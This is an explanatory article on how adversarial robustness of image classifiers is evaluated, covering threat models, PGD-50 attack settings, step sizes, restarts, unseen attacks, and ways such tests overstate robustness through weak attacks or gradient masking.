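# Testing adversarial robustness with PGD-50, several radii and unseen attacks: what the results can and cannot show

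## What does an adversarial robustness test measure?

An adversarial robustness test estimates how often an image classifier still gives the right label after someone has altered a picture to fool it. An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is a poor guide to its robustness, because it can label nearly every photograph in a test set correctly and then fail on almost all of them after changes too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that a model misclassifies it, though its true label stays the same.

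The usual test runs an attack, an algorithm that looks for adversarial examples, on every picture in a test set and counts the pictures that the classifier still gets right. A common choice is PGD-50, which runs projected gradient descent for 50 steps. Papers on new defences often report results for PGD-50 at several perturbation sizes and for a few attacks not used in training, and present them as evidence of general robustness. These results measure something narrower than the word "robustness" suggests, which affects how well they support that claim.

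Most of the results come from three datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. ImageNet has more than 14 million labelled photographs, though most tests use a subset with a thousand classes or fewer.

### What the attacker may do

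A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. No classifier can withstand an attacker who can change the whole image without limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim without a threat model is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. They divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

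The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The standard assumption is white-box access, which means that the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute how changing any pixel would change the output. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box attacker, who can only query the model or train a substitute for it (Dong, Fu and colleagues, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, 2019), but the reverse isn't true.

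The perturbation set Δ defines the attacker's capabilities. It contains all the altered versions of an input that the threat model allows. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, and a perturbation δ is a list of the same length that is added to it. Most threat models limit the size of δ, which is measured with a norm.

Suppose an attacker changes three pixel values by +2, −3 and +6 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and leaves the rest unchanged.

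- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any value: 6.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length: √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.

Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so the same perturbation measures 6/255, 7/255 and 11/255, or about 0.024, 0.027 and 0.043.

The radius, ε, is the largest perturbation the threat model permits, measured in the chosen norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of them at once, each by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses this radius for its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard. It also uses an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for ImageNet. The radius for MNIST is usually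 much larger. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

These radii are conventions. Researchers chose values at which the true label should stay the same, but nobody checks this assumption image by image. It fails at large radii. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, and a classifier's mistakes on grey squares are uninformative.

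Norms are also a crude model of real attackers, who have no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ limit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend using norms because a precise limit makes claims testable, and because a model that fails against tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. This is a good argument for taking failures seriously, but it gives no comparable reason to be reassured when a model passes.

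### Robust accuracy and attack accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly for every perturbation in the perturbation set. Let c(x, y) equal 1 when the classifier gives input x its true label y, and 0 when it doesn't. Over N test inputs,

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ minimum over δ in Δ of c(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

Since c is either 0 or 1, a single perturbation in the set that makes c equal 0 gives that input a score of 0, even if all the others are harmless.

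Nobody can find this minimum by checking every case. Each value in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 whole-step settings within a radius of 8/255, so one picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Cleverer exact methods are also limited. Croce and colleagues note that for norm-bounded perturbations the problem is NP-hard (roughly, nobody knows an efficient general method) even for neural networks with a single layer. Random sampling takes little compute but is nearly useless for finding rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

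So testers search, and the search is the attack. An attack A takes an input x and returns one altered version, A(x), chosen to make the classifier err. The score c is awkward to search on directly, because it jumps from 1 to 0 with no slope in between to follow. White-box attacks therefore usually climb a smooth stand-in, the loss, which grows as the model's confidence in the true label falls. Attack accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack has run, which Dong and colleagues write in essentially this form:

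attack accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ c(A(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the attack stays inside the perturbation set, A(xᵢ) is one of the altered versions over which robust accuracy takes its minimum, so the value at A(xᵢ) can't be lower than that minimum. Each term of the attack sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term of the robust sum, which means attack accuracy is at least as high as robust accuracy. The two are equal only when the attack succeeds on every input that has an adversarial example.

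Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a classifier keeps 50% accuracy under some attack, its robust accuracy is at most 50%, and the attack result doesn't rule out zero. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the prediction, which researchers call certified robustness.

The evidence is lopsided for the same reason. An adversarial example, once found, is proof of failure on that input: anyone can feed it to the model and see the wrong label. A failed search proves nothing by itself, since a better search of the same set might have succeeded. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a sensible check. The tester builds a copy of the defence, as close to the original as possible, with an adversarial example planted in it on purpose, and runs the same attack on the copy. An attack that misses the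 planted example has no business vouching for the original. (An attack that finds it has passed a sanity check, and may still miss the examples in the original.)

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the true adversarial risk and the loss that the attack causes. The true adversarial risk is the average worst-case loss over the perturbation set. An ordinary accuracy test gives an unbiased estimate, with sampling errors that can go in either direction. An attack can only err by missing adversarial examples, which makes the model look safer than it is. Testing on more images reduces the sampling error but not this bias.

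*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about current benchmarks. A high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and you cannot tell which from the score alone.

### Training against an attack

Attacks are also the main ingredient of the best-known defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses:

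minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the altered version of x with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make that loss low. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the training program runs a short attack on the current model, replaces the pictures with the altered ones, and updates the parameters on those.

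Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against a seven-step attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. Training against attacks commonly reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

If the inner maximum is small for an input, no perturbation in Δ can fool the model on that input, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Training doesn't establish this guarantee, because it only approximates the maximum with a seven-step search that can miss worse perturbations. Even an exact solution would guarantee nothing about perturbations outside Δ.

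### Four ways for a test attack to be new

An unseen attack is one that nobody used to train or tune the defence under test. The term covers very different kinds of test, including four that should be kept separate.

A test can keep the limits used in training and search within them with a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against the seven-step attack it had trained on and 45.8% against a 20-step version. On 10,000 test images, at least 420 therefore had an adversarial example within the limits that the shorter search had missed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later ran a combination of four attacks on 49 published models. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than in the original paper, which means the earlier figures had been too high. One of these, a CIFAR-10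 model from Mądry's group, fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

A distinct-radius attack keeps the training norm and changes ε. Any perturbation allowed at a smaller radius is also allowed at a larger one, so true robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as the radius grows, and the fall can be steep. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) attacked an MNIST model trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Its error was 1.7% at that radius and 100% at 0.4, even though the model could reject low-confidence inputs.

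Switching to another norm changes the shape of the set of allowed changes as well as its size. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 0.5 can change a single value by half the full range, which an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over 0.5, so neither set contains the other. Stutz and colleagues count ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks as unseen for a model trained only in ℓ∞, along with ℓ0 attacks, which limit how many values may change.

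Finally, the attacker may make a different kind of change. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks that add fog or snow, or that warp the image. The fog attack adjusts the settings of an algorithm for drawing artificial fog until the classifier errs. The warping attack moves pixels, so ε limits how far a pixel may move, not how much its brightness may change. A slight shift can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object into a light one, which is a large change in the ℓ∞ norm, even though a person still sees the same object. The upper-bound argument still applies, but Δ is now the set of permitted warps or fogs.

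Papers disagree about which attacks count as unseen. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) proposes a definition that compares the set of perturbations used in training with the set used at test time. If the test set lies inside the training set, the attack is "foreseen", and robustness carries over automatically because the worst case over a smaller set can't be worse. If the test set strictly contains the training set, the attack is "unforeseen". This definition helps expose a real problem in evaluations. The paper observes that one well-known defence trained on a broad perceptual attack that already contained a large portion of the supposedly unseen attacks in its own evaluation. The definition fits a larger radius well. It fits another norm or a fog attack less well, because those sets usually only overlap with the training set. The tester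 can make them fit by letting the attacker choose between the old perturbations and the new ones.

The meaning of a failure also depends on the kind of test. A stronger search of the same set gives a better estimate of the quantity that the defence's designers reported, so a large drop counts directly against their claim. Testing another radius, norm or kind of change measures a different quantity. In fairness to defenders, Carlini and colleagues insist that an ℓ∞ adversarial example doesn't break a defence whose designers claimed only ℓ2 robustness, though it may show that the defence has limited use in practice. Designers who claim robustness to attacks in general can't dismiss such a failure as outside their claim.

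## How does PGD-50 work, and why is one fixed attack used?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters an image in many small steps meant to raise the model's loss, and moves the image back into the set of allowed perturbations whenever a step takes it outside. PGD-50 takes 50 of these steps. The word "descent" is slightly wrong, because the attack tries to increase the loss. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) note this in a footnote to *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* but keep the standard acronym.

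PGD extends a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss. One step is often enough to fool an ordinary network. FGSM cut the accuracy of an MNIST classifier built by Mądry and colleagues from 99.2% to 6.4%. It is a much weaker test of models trained on attacks. One such model, from the same group, kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. A gradient describes the loss close to the current image, so it may be very inaccurate after one long step. PGD takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each.

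### A single run

With an ℓ∞ limit, one run goes as follows.

1. The program shifts each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and +ε, so that the search starts at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For CIFAR-10 this is a list of 3,072 numbers, which give the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises.
3. It moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α, the step size: up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
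4. It projects the result back into the ball, the set of points within ε of the original image. Any value that has moved more than ε from its original goes back to the limit.
5. It clips every value to the valid range, 0 to 255 (or 0 to 1 after rescaling).
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has taken 50 steps.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and ∇ₓL for the gradient,

xₖ₊₁ = clip( Π[ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) ] )

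If a pixel has a value of 100 and the attack uses a radius of 8 and a step of 2, all on the 0-to-255 scale, the value can range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the first step raises it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. For a pixel value of 3, the radius alone would allow −5 to 11, but pixel values can't be negative, so clipping limits the range to 0 to 11.

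Using only the sign of the gradient suits the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each value separately. Moving one value less does not allow another to move more. If the loss were linear, the best step of a given ℓ∞ size would therefore move every value by the full amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

In ℓ2, all the values share one budget. The usual update divides the gradient g by its own length, so that each step has length α whatever the size of the gradient:

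xₖ₊₁ = clip( Π[ xₖ + α · g / ‖g‖₂ ] )

The ℓ2 projection scales down the whole perturbation if its length exceeds ε. For two pixel values with a gradient of (3, −4) and α = 1, the ℓ∞ step is (+1, −1) and the ℓ2 step is (+0.6, −0.8). The ℓ2 attack therefore makes larger changes to the pixels that affect the loss most. Some papers don't divide the gradient by its length. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) writes the ℓ2 update with the raw gradient, so the length of each step depends on the model, and the image barely changes where gradients are tiny.

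Small details of the code can change the result. Many networks rescale their inputs before the first layer, and a radius of 8/255 applied to the rescaled values no longer corresponds to 8 steps of brightness. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, convert each image back to raw pixels before attacking it, then rescale the result. They also report that in early experiments they mistakenly attacked the model's full training loss, including a term that penalised sensitivity to small changes. That term worked against the attack and made the model look far more robust than it was.

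The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. A common alternative is the margin loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Gowal and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well on most models. Their version of PGD checks the prediction after every step and keeps any image that the model misclassifies. A version that returns only the final image can miss an adversarial example that it reached at an earlier step.

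A restart repeats the whole run from a new random point. The classifier is counted as failing on an image if any run succeeds, so adding restarts to an existing set can't raise its accuracy under attack.

### Untargeted and targeted runs

The updates above are untargeted, so they only push the image away from its true label. A targeted run picks a wrong class t and lowers the loss for that class by replacing y with t in the formula and subtracting the step instead of adding it.

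An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class beats the true one, but it can miss errors that a targeted attack would find, because it may climb towards a class that never wins. Gowal and colleagues give a toy example with one input value and three classes. Class 1 comes close to beating the true class at one end of the allowed range, and class 2 beats it at the other end. An untargeted run follows whichever wrong class is ahead at its starting point, so half of all random starts climb towards class 1 and fail. Two untargeted runs find the error with a probability of 75%, while a single run aimed at class 2 always finds it.

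Targeting every wrong class in turn also helped on real models. With the same number of gradient computations, it lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for tuned untargeted PGD. Targeting a single random class is usually an easier test for the model, especially when there are many classes. Two ImageNet models looked equally robust when Gowal and colleagues targeted the most likely wrong classes in turn, although an earlier test with random targets had put one of them ahead. Anyone reporting "PGD-50 accuracy" should therefore say whether the attack was targeted and, if so, how the target classes were chosen.

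### How long should a step be?

At least three rules for the step size, α, are in use. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) sets α to a quarter of the radius, ε, for a 50-step attack with ten restarts. At a radius of 8/255 this gives 2/255, the step that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 and that *SDM* (2026), a paper on a new attack, still uses. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, divide ε by the square root of the number of steps, which gives about 1.13/255 for 50 steps at the same radius. Khan and colleagues use 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, which gives 0.4/255.

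| Rule | Step size | Total travel | Steps from centre to edge | Steps from edge to edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/4 | 2/255 | 100/255 | 4 | 8 |
| ε/√50 | 1.13/255 | 56.6/255 | 8 | 15 |
| 2.5ε/50 | 0.4/255 | 20/255 | 20 | 40 |

All three rules let a pixel value cross the whole ball, which is 16/255 wide, but they leave different numbers of steps to spare. With steps of 2/255, a value can move from one limit to the other six times in 50 steps, which helps the attack explore but makes it hard to settle on a precise value. With steps of 0.4/255, a value that starts at the wrong limit needs 40 of its 50 steps to reach the other one, so it gets there only if the gradient hardly ever changes sign on the way.

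The theoretical reason to try the square-root rule is that step sizes proportional to 1/√(number of steps) are optimal for non-smooth convex functions. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the rule isn't guaranteed to work.

All three rules scale the step with the radius, which is necessary when testing at several radii. If a tester fixes the step at 0.5/255 for every radius, fifty steps cover at most 25/255. That is enough for a ball of radius 8/255, but in a ball of radius 32/255 a value that starts at the centre can't reach the edge. A random start doesn't solve the problem, because a value can reach the upper limit only if it starts within 25/255 of it, and only 39% of starting points do (25 out of 64, ignoring clipping). The attack gets relatively weaker as the radius grows, so the model's accuracy seems to fall more slowly than it really does.

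Published attack settings are easy to copy, but they may not suit a different radius. Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST with 40 steps of 0.01, which can travel 0.4 in total. That is enough for their radius of 0.3 but too little for a radius of 0.5. For this reason, *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) set the step to 2ε/40 when it retrained and tested the model at radii from 0.1 to 1.0.

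How much the step size matters depends on the model. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) reran its tests with steps of 2ε/40 instead of ε/4, and its defence still beat the undefended models. Croce and Hein found much larger effects on some models when they ran PGD with 100 steps, five restarts and three step sizes. At a radius of about 8/255, a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang scored 61.40% with steps of ε/10, 53.79% with ε/4 and 38.23% with 2ε. A model trained with TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, changed little, scoring 54.25%, 54.20% and 55.28%. Wang and Zhang's model therefore looks 7 points more robust than the TRADES model with the smallest step, but 17 points less robust with the largest.

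### Are 50 steps enough?

The best early evidence that PGD converges comes from Mądry and colleagues. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball, so the runs had reached many different points with nearly equal loss. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They also acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

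Runs that reach similar losses can still differ in whether they fool the model, because an image whose loss is close to the point where the prediction flips can be classified correctly after one run and incorrectly after the next. Accuracy on their MNIST model fell as the total number of steps across restarts grew: 93.2% with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. As the previous section described, their CIFAR-10 model also lost accuracy when the attack went from 7 steps to 20.

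After the first few dozen steps, adding more usually makes less difference. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) tested one CIFAR-10 model with PGD and reported accuracy of 53.73% with 10 steps, 52.54% with 20 and 52.18% with 50. In the study that introduced the fog and snow attacks, Kang and colleagues reran their 200-step tests with 50 steps and found only minor differences. This is good evidence that 50 steps are enough for the models they tested, all of which were adversarially trained. It doesn't show that 50 steps are enough for other kinds of defence, whose loss may be much harder to maximise.

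Restarts follow the same pattern. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), using ten restarts instead of one lowered an ImageNet model's accuracy from 28.73% to 27.81%. Gowal and colleagues used many more restarts on an MNIST model from Mądry's group. The model's accuracy was 89.03% under a tuned attack with 100 steps and 50 restarts, and 88.21% with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts. The larger attack used 360 times as much computation to lower accuracy by another 0.82 percentage points.

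Changing the attack can lower accuracy more than adding steps to it. The CIFAR-10 model that scored 52.18% under PGD-50 scored 48.50% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks. That drop is more than twice the drop from PGD-10 to PGD-50. A flat curve from 20 to 50 steps therefore shows that running PGD longer gains little, but the model may still have adversarial examples that this search doesn't find.

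### Why testers use more steps than trainers

In their transfer study, Kang and colleagues used 10 steps in training and 50 in testing for most attacks, to make sure that PGD converged in the test. They used fewer steps in training to limit computation. Training attacked every image on each of 90 passes through the data, so even 10 steps required 900 gradient computations per image, while a test attacks each image only once.

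A longer test attack also helps detect models that resist only the short attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples could overfit to them and have no robustness to PGD. Later work calls this "catastrophic overfitting" when it happens suddenly. In *Fast is better than free*, FGSM training at a radius of 8/255 collapsed to 0% robust accuracy when the step was longer than 11/255. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) ran 50-step PGD with ten restarts on a model that had just recovered from such a collapse, to check that it hadn't merely overfitted to its training attack.

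The number of steps varies between papers. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) trained an image anomaly detector with 10-step attacks and tested it with 1,000-step ones. Khan and colleagues used 40 steps for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10. The number 50 is a convention rather than the result of a theorem, and Mądry and colleagues didn't use it. By 50 steps the curve has flattened on many adversarially trained models, and the attack is still short enough to run many times.

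### The case for one fixed attack

The most practical reason for choosing one setting and keeping it is that attacks take a lot of computation. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. PGD-50 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 500,000 gradient computations, and a table with five ℓ∞ radii and five ℓ2 radii takes 5 million. Gowal and colleagues allowed their largest attack 1.8 million gradient computations for a single image.

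Using a fixed attack also helps separate the effect of perturbation size from that of search effort. If a tester used 20 steps at 4/255 and 200 at 16/255, a drop in accuracy could come from the larger radius, the longer search, or both. With 50 steps at each radius and a step size proportional to ε, the attack can move the same distance relative to the radius in every run. The separation is still imperfect because a larger ball may be harder to search.

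The third argument is reproducibility. Anyone can rerun PGD-50 given its norm, radius, step size, loss and number of restarts, whereas an attack that an expert has adjusted by hand for one defence is harder to repeat. The label alone isn't enough, because papers label restarts differently. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, the "PGD-50" column includes ten restarts, while *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* calls the same combination "PGD-50-10". In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), "PGD-10k" means 10,000 restarts.

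I think the weakest argument for a fixed attack is also the most common one, that it compares defences fairly. The same 50 steps may find nearly every reachable adversarial example in one model and miss most of them in another, as Croce and Hein's results for different step sizes suggest. Gowal and colleagues report that the usual settings (signed steps of a constant size, typically around ε/10, with cross-entropy loss) were sub-optimal on every model and dataset they had tried over a year. On the TRADES model, a public leaderboard listed 56.53% accuracy after 1,000 signed steps. Their tuned attack lowered it to 54.05% with 20 runs of 50 steps, also 1,000 gradients per image. They recommend tuning the attack for each model. A fixed PGD-50 is reasonable for comparing one model at different radii, or several models with similar training, but risky for ranking defences that work by different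 means.

### What the results look like in a paper

A typical table has a row for each defence and a column for each attack. The first column shows accuracy on unaltered images. Tables for several radii are simpler. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence that filters images before classification, reports these PGD results for one model.

| ℓ∞ radius | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
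| Accuracy in ℓ∞ | 76.13% | 74.66% | 68.25% | 62.96% | 58.62% |
| **ℓ2 radius** | **0.5** | **1.0** | **1.5** | **2.0** | **3.0** |
| Accuracy in ℓ2 | 76.71% | 74.07% | 73.01% | 70.89% | 69.30% |

Each percentage is an upper bound for its own norm and radius only. The columns pair the two norms for convenience, and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 has no special relation to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The attacker in this test didn't know about the defence, so the slow decline is less reassuring than it looks. *DRIFT* refers readers to its adaptive attacks for a stricter assessment.

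Other papers report PGD-50 alongside different kinds of attack. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) lists it as a "known" attack, along with a variant that alters the code a generative model uses to produce the image. Its "unseen" attacks include fog, snow, warping and ℓ2 attacks. "Known" refers to the type of perturbation, since the paper's standard adversarially trained baseline was trained on attacks of only five steps. *MAPE* (2026) also sets its iterative attacks to 50 steps at 8/255, but it makes the adversarial examples on substitute models and then tests the defended model on them. This is a black-box test, which is usually weaker.

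Attack settings can vary even within a paper. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) attacked its CIFAR-10 models with 50 steps in ℓ2 (radius 0.5) and ℓ1 (radius 12) but 40 steps in ℓ∞ (radius 0.03). It used ten restarts and the first 1,000 test images. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, more than four times the accuracy gap between PGD-20 and PGD-50 in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*.

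## When does PGD-50 overstate robustness?

PGD-50 overstates robustness when its 50 steps fail to find adversarial examples that exist in the perturbation set. The error is a few percentage points on most adversarially trained models, but it can be much larger. One CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested kept 85.73% accuracy under PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, but only 0.54% with the margin loss. AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks, reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

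### Step size and restarts

A CIFAR-10 model by Zhang and Wang (2019) shows how much the step size can matter. Its designers reported 60.6% accuracy under attack. (The same two researchers built the Wang and Zhang model of the previous section.) Croce and Hein ran the same step-size test on it, with 100 steps of PGD and five restarts, but this time they used cross-entropy loss. Accuracy was 67.38% with steps of ε/10, 66.79% with ε/4 and 57.31% with 2ε. The first 50 steps of each run are a PGD-50 attack, so PGD-50 with the same settings couldn't have found more adversarial examples. AutoAttack cut accuracy to 36.64%, so PGD overstated robustness by at least 20 points even with the best of the three step sizes.

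A step of 2ε is as wide as the whole ball, so it moves each pixel value to one of its two limits, and the attack only tries the ball's corners. Croce and Hein liken this to an informed random search. On most models it is a weaker attack than one with a smaller step. The model from Mądry's group kept 46.46% accuracy with a step of 2ε and 44.83% with ε/4. Where the larger step does better, they suspect that the defence has made the loss unsuitable for following gradients.

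Their remedy, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size during the run. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at fixed points. In a 100-step run, the first three checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. The average gain was small, though, with accuracy at 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best single fixed setting.

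PGD-50 can also overstate robustness when it is run with too few restarts. If one run from a random start succeeds with probability p, then at least one of R runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. Gowal and colleagues give a harder version of their toy example in which two runs succeed only 25% of the time, so p is about 13%. An attacker would need 32 runs for a 99% chance of finding that error. They also attacked random three-class linear classifiers a million times. PGD with two restarts found 96.16% of the errors that existed, but only 92.39% when just one wrong class was within reach. Good classifiers leave few wrong classes within reach, so untargeted PGD becomes less reliable as models improve.

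PGD can overstate robustness even when it is carefully tuned. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, tuned PGD separately for each model and ran it five times per image. They compared it with their own attack, which starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary towards it. On an MNIST model from Mądry's group, at a radius of 0.33, accuracy was 60.1% under PGD and 49.1% under the new attack. On the group's CIFAR-10 model, the two attacks differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

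### When the loss goes flat

A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy depends on those probabilities, which causes trouble when the model is extremely confident. For two classes, with scores z_y for the true label and z_w for the wrong one, the formula that Croce and Hein give for the gradient reduces to

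∇CE = (1 − p_y) · ∇(z_w − z_y)

where p_y is the probability of the true label. The second factor gives the direction in which to change the image. The first factor approaches zero as p_y approaches 1.

Suppose a model gives an image scores of 5 and 3, and someone then multiplies all its scores by 10 or by 100.

| Scores | Difference | p_y | 1 − p_y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
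| 50 and 30 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 500 and 300 | 200 | almost exactly 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |

All three versions give every image the same label, so they have the same adversarial examples. The ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient does not weaken it. But programs usually store gradients in single precision, where the smallest positive value is about 10⁻⁴⁵, and in the last row the computed gradient is exactly zero. Because zero has no sign, the attack never leaves its starting point.

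Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), and that dividing the model's scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. With cross-entropy, PGD left the model at 78.94% accuracy for all three step sizes, close to its 81.30% on unaltered images. With the margin loss and steps of ε/4, the model's accuracy was 40.28%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had not made this mistake in their own evaluation. An accuracy that doesn't change at all with the step size is a good reason to check whether PGD is changing the image from one step to the next.

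The margin loss avoids softmax by comparing the scores directly, but extreme rescaling can still distort it. Croce and Hein therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap between the true class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is the negative of this ratio. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the ratio is 2/4, and multiplying the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged at 200/400. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered average accuracy under APGD from 54.00% to 48.53%, over six times the average gain from adjusting the step size.

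### Gradient masking

Saturation is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences whose designers claimed white-box security without a formal proof, all from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking that the paper calls obfuscated gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarises the three types of obfuscated gradients.

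The first is the shattered gradient, which occurs when part of the defence has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Changing a value from 100 to 101 leaves the output at 96, so the gradient is zero. Changing it from 103 to 105 moves the output from 96 to 112. Adversarial examples can exploit that jump, but PGD can't find it by following the gradient. JPEG compression, which many researchers have tried as a defence, also involves rounding.

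An attacker who knows about the rounding can use the real defence to compute the prediction and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the simplest approximation is to assume the defence left the image unchanged. A more elaborate one is a second network trained to imitate the defence.

Randomised defences produce stochastic gradients. If a model adds fresh noise to every input, two gradients at the same image can point in different directions, so a single gradient is unreliable and the attacker averages many. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they attacked three randomised models. Each model's robust accuracy was lower than its designers had reported, and one fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

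Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network repeatedly and feed each output into the next run. The overall gradient is then a product of many factors, and it can become too small or too large to be much use for choosing a step. For example, fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million.

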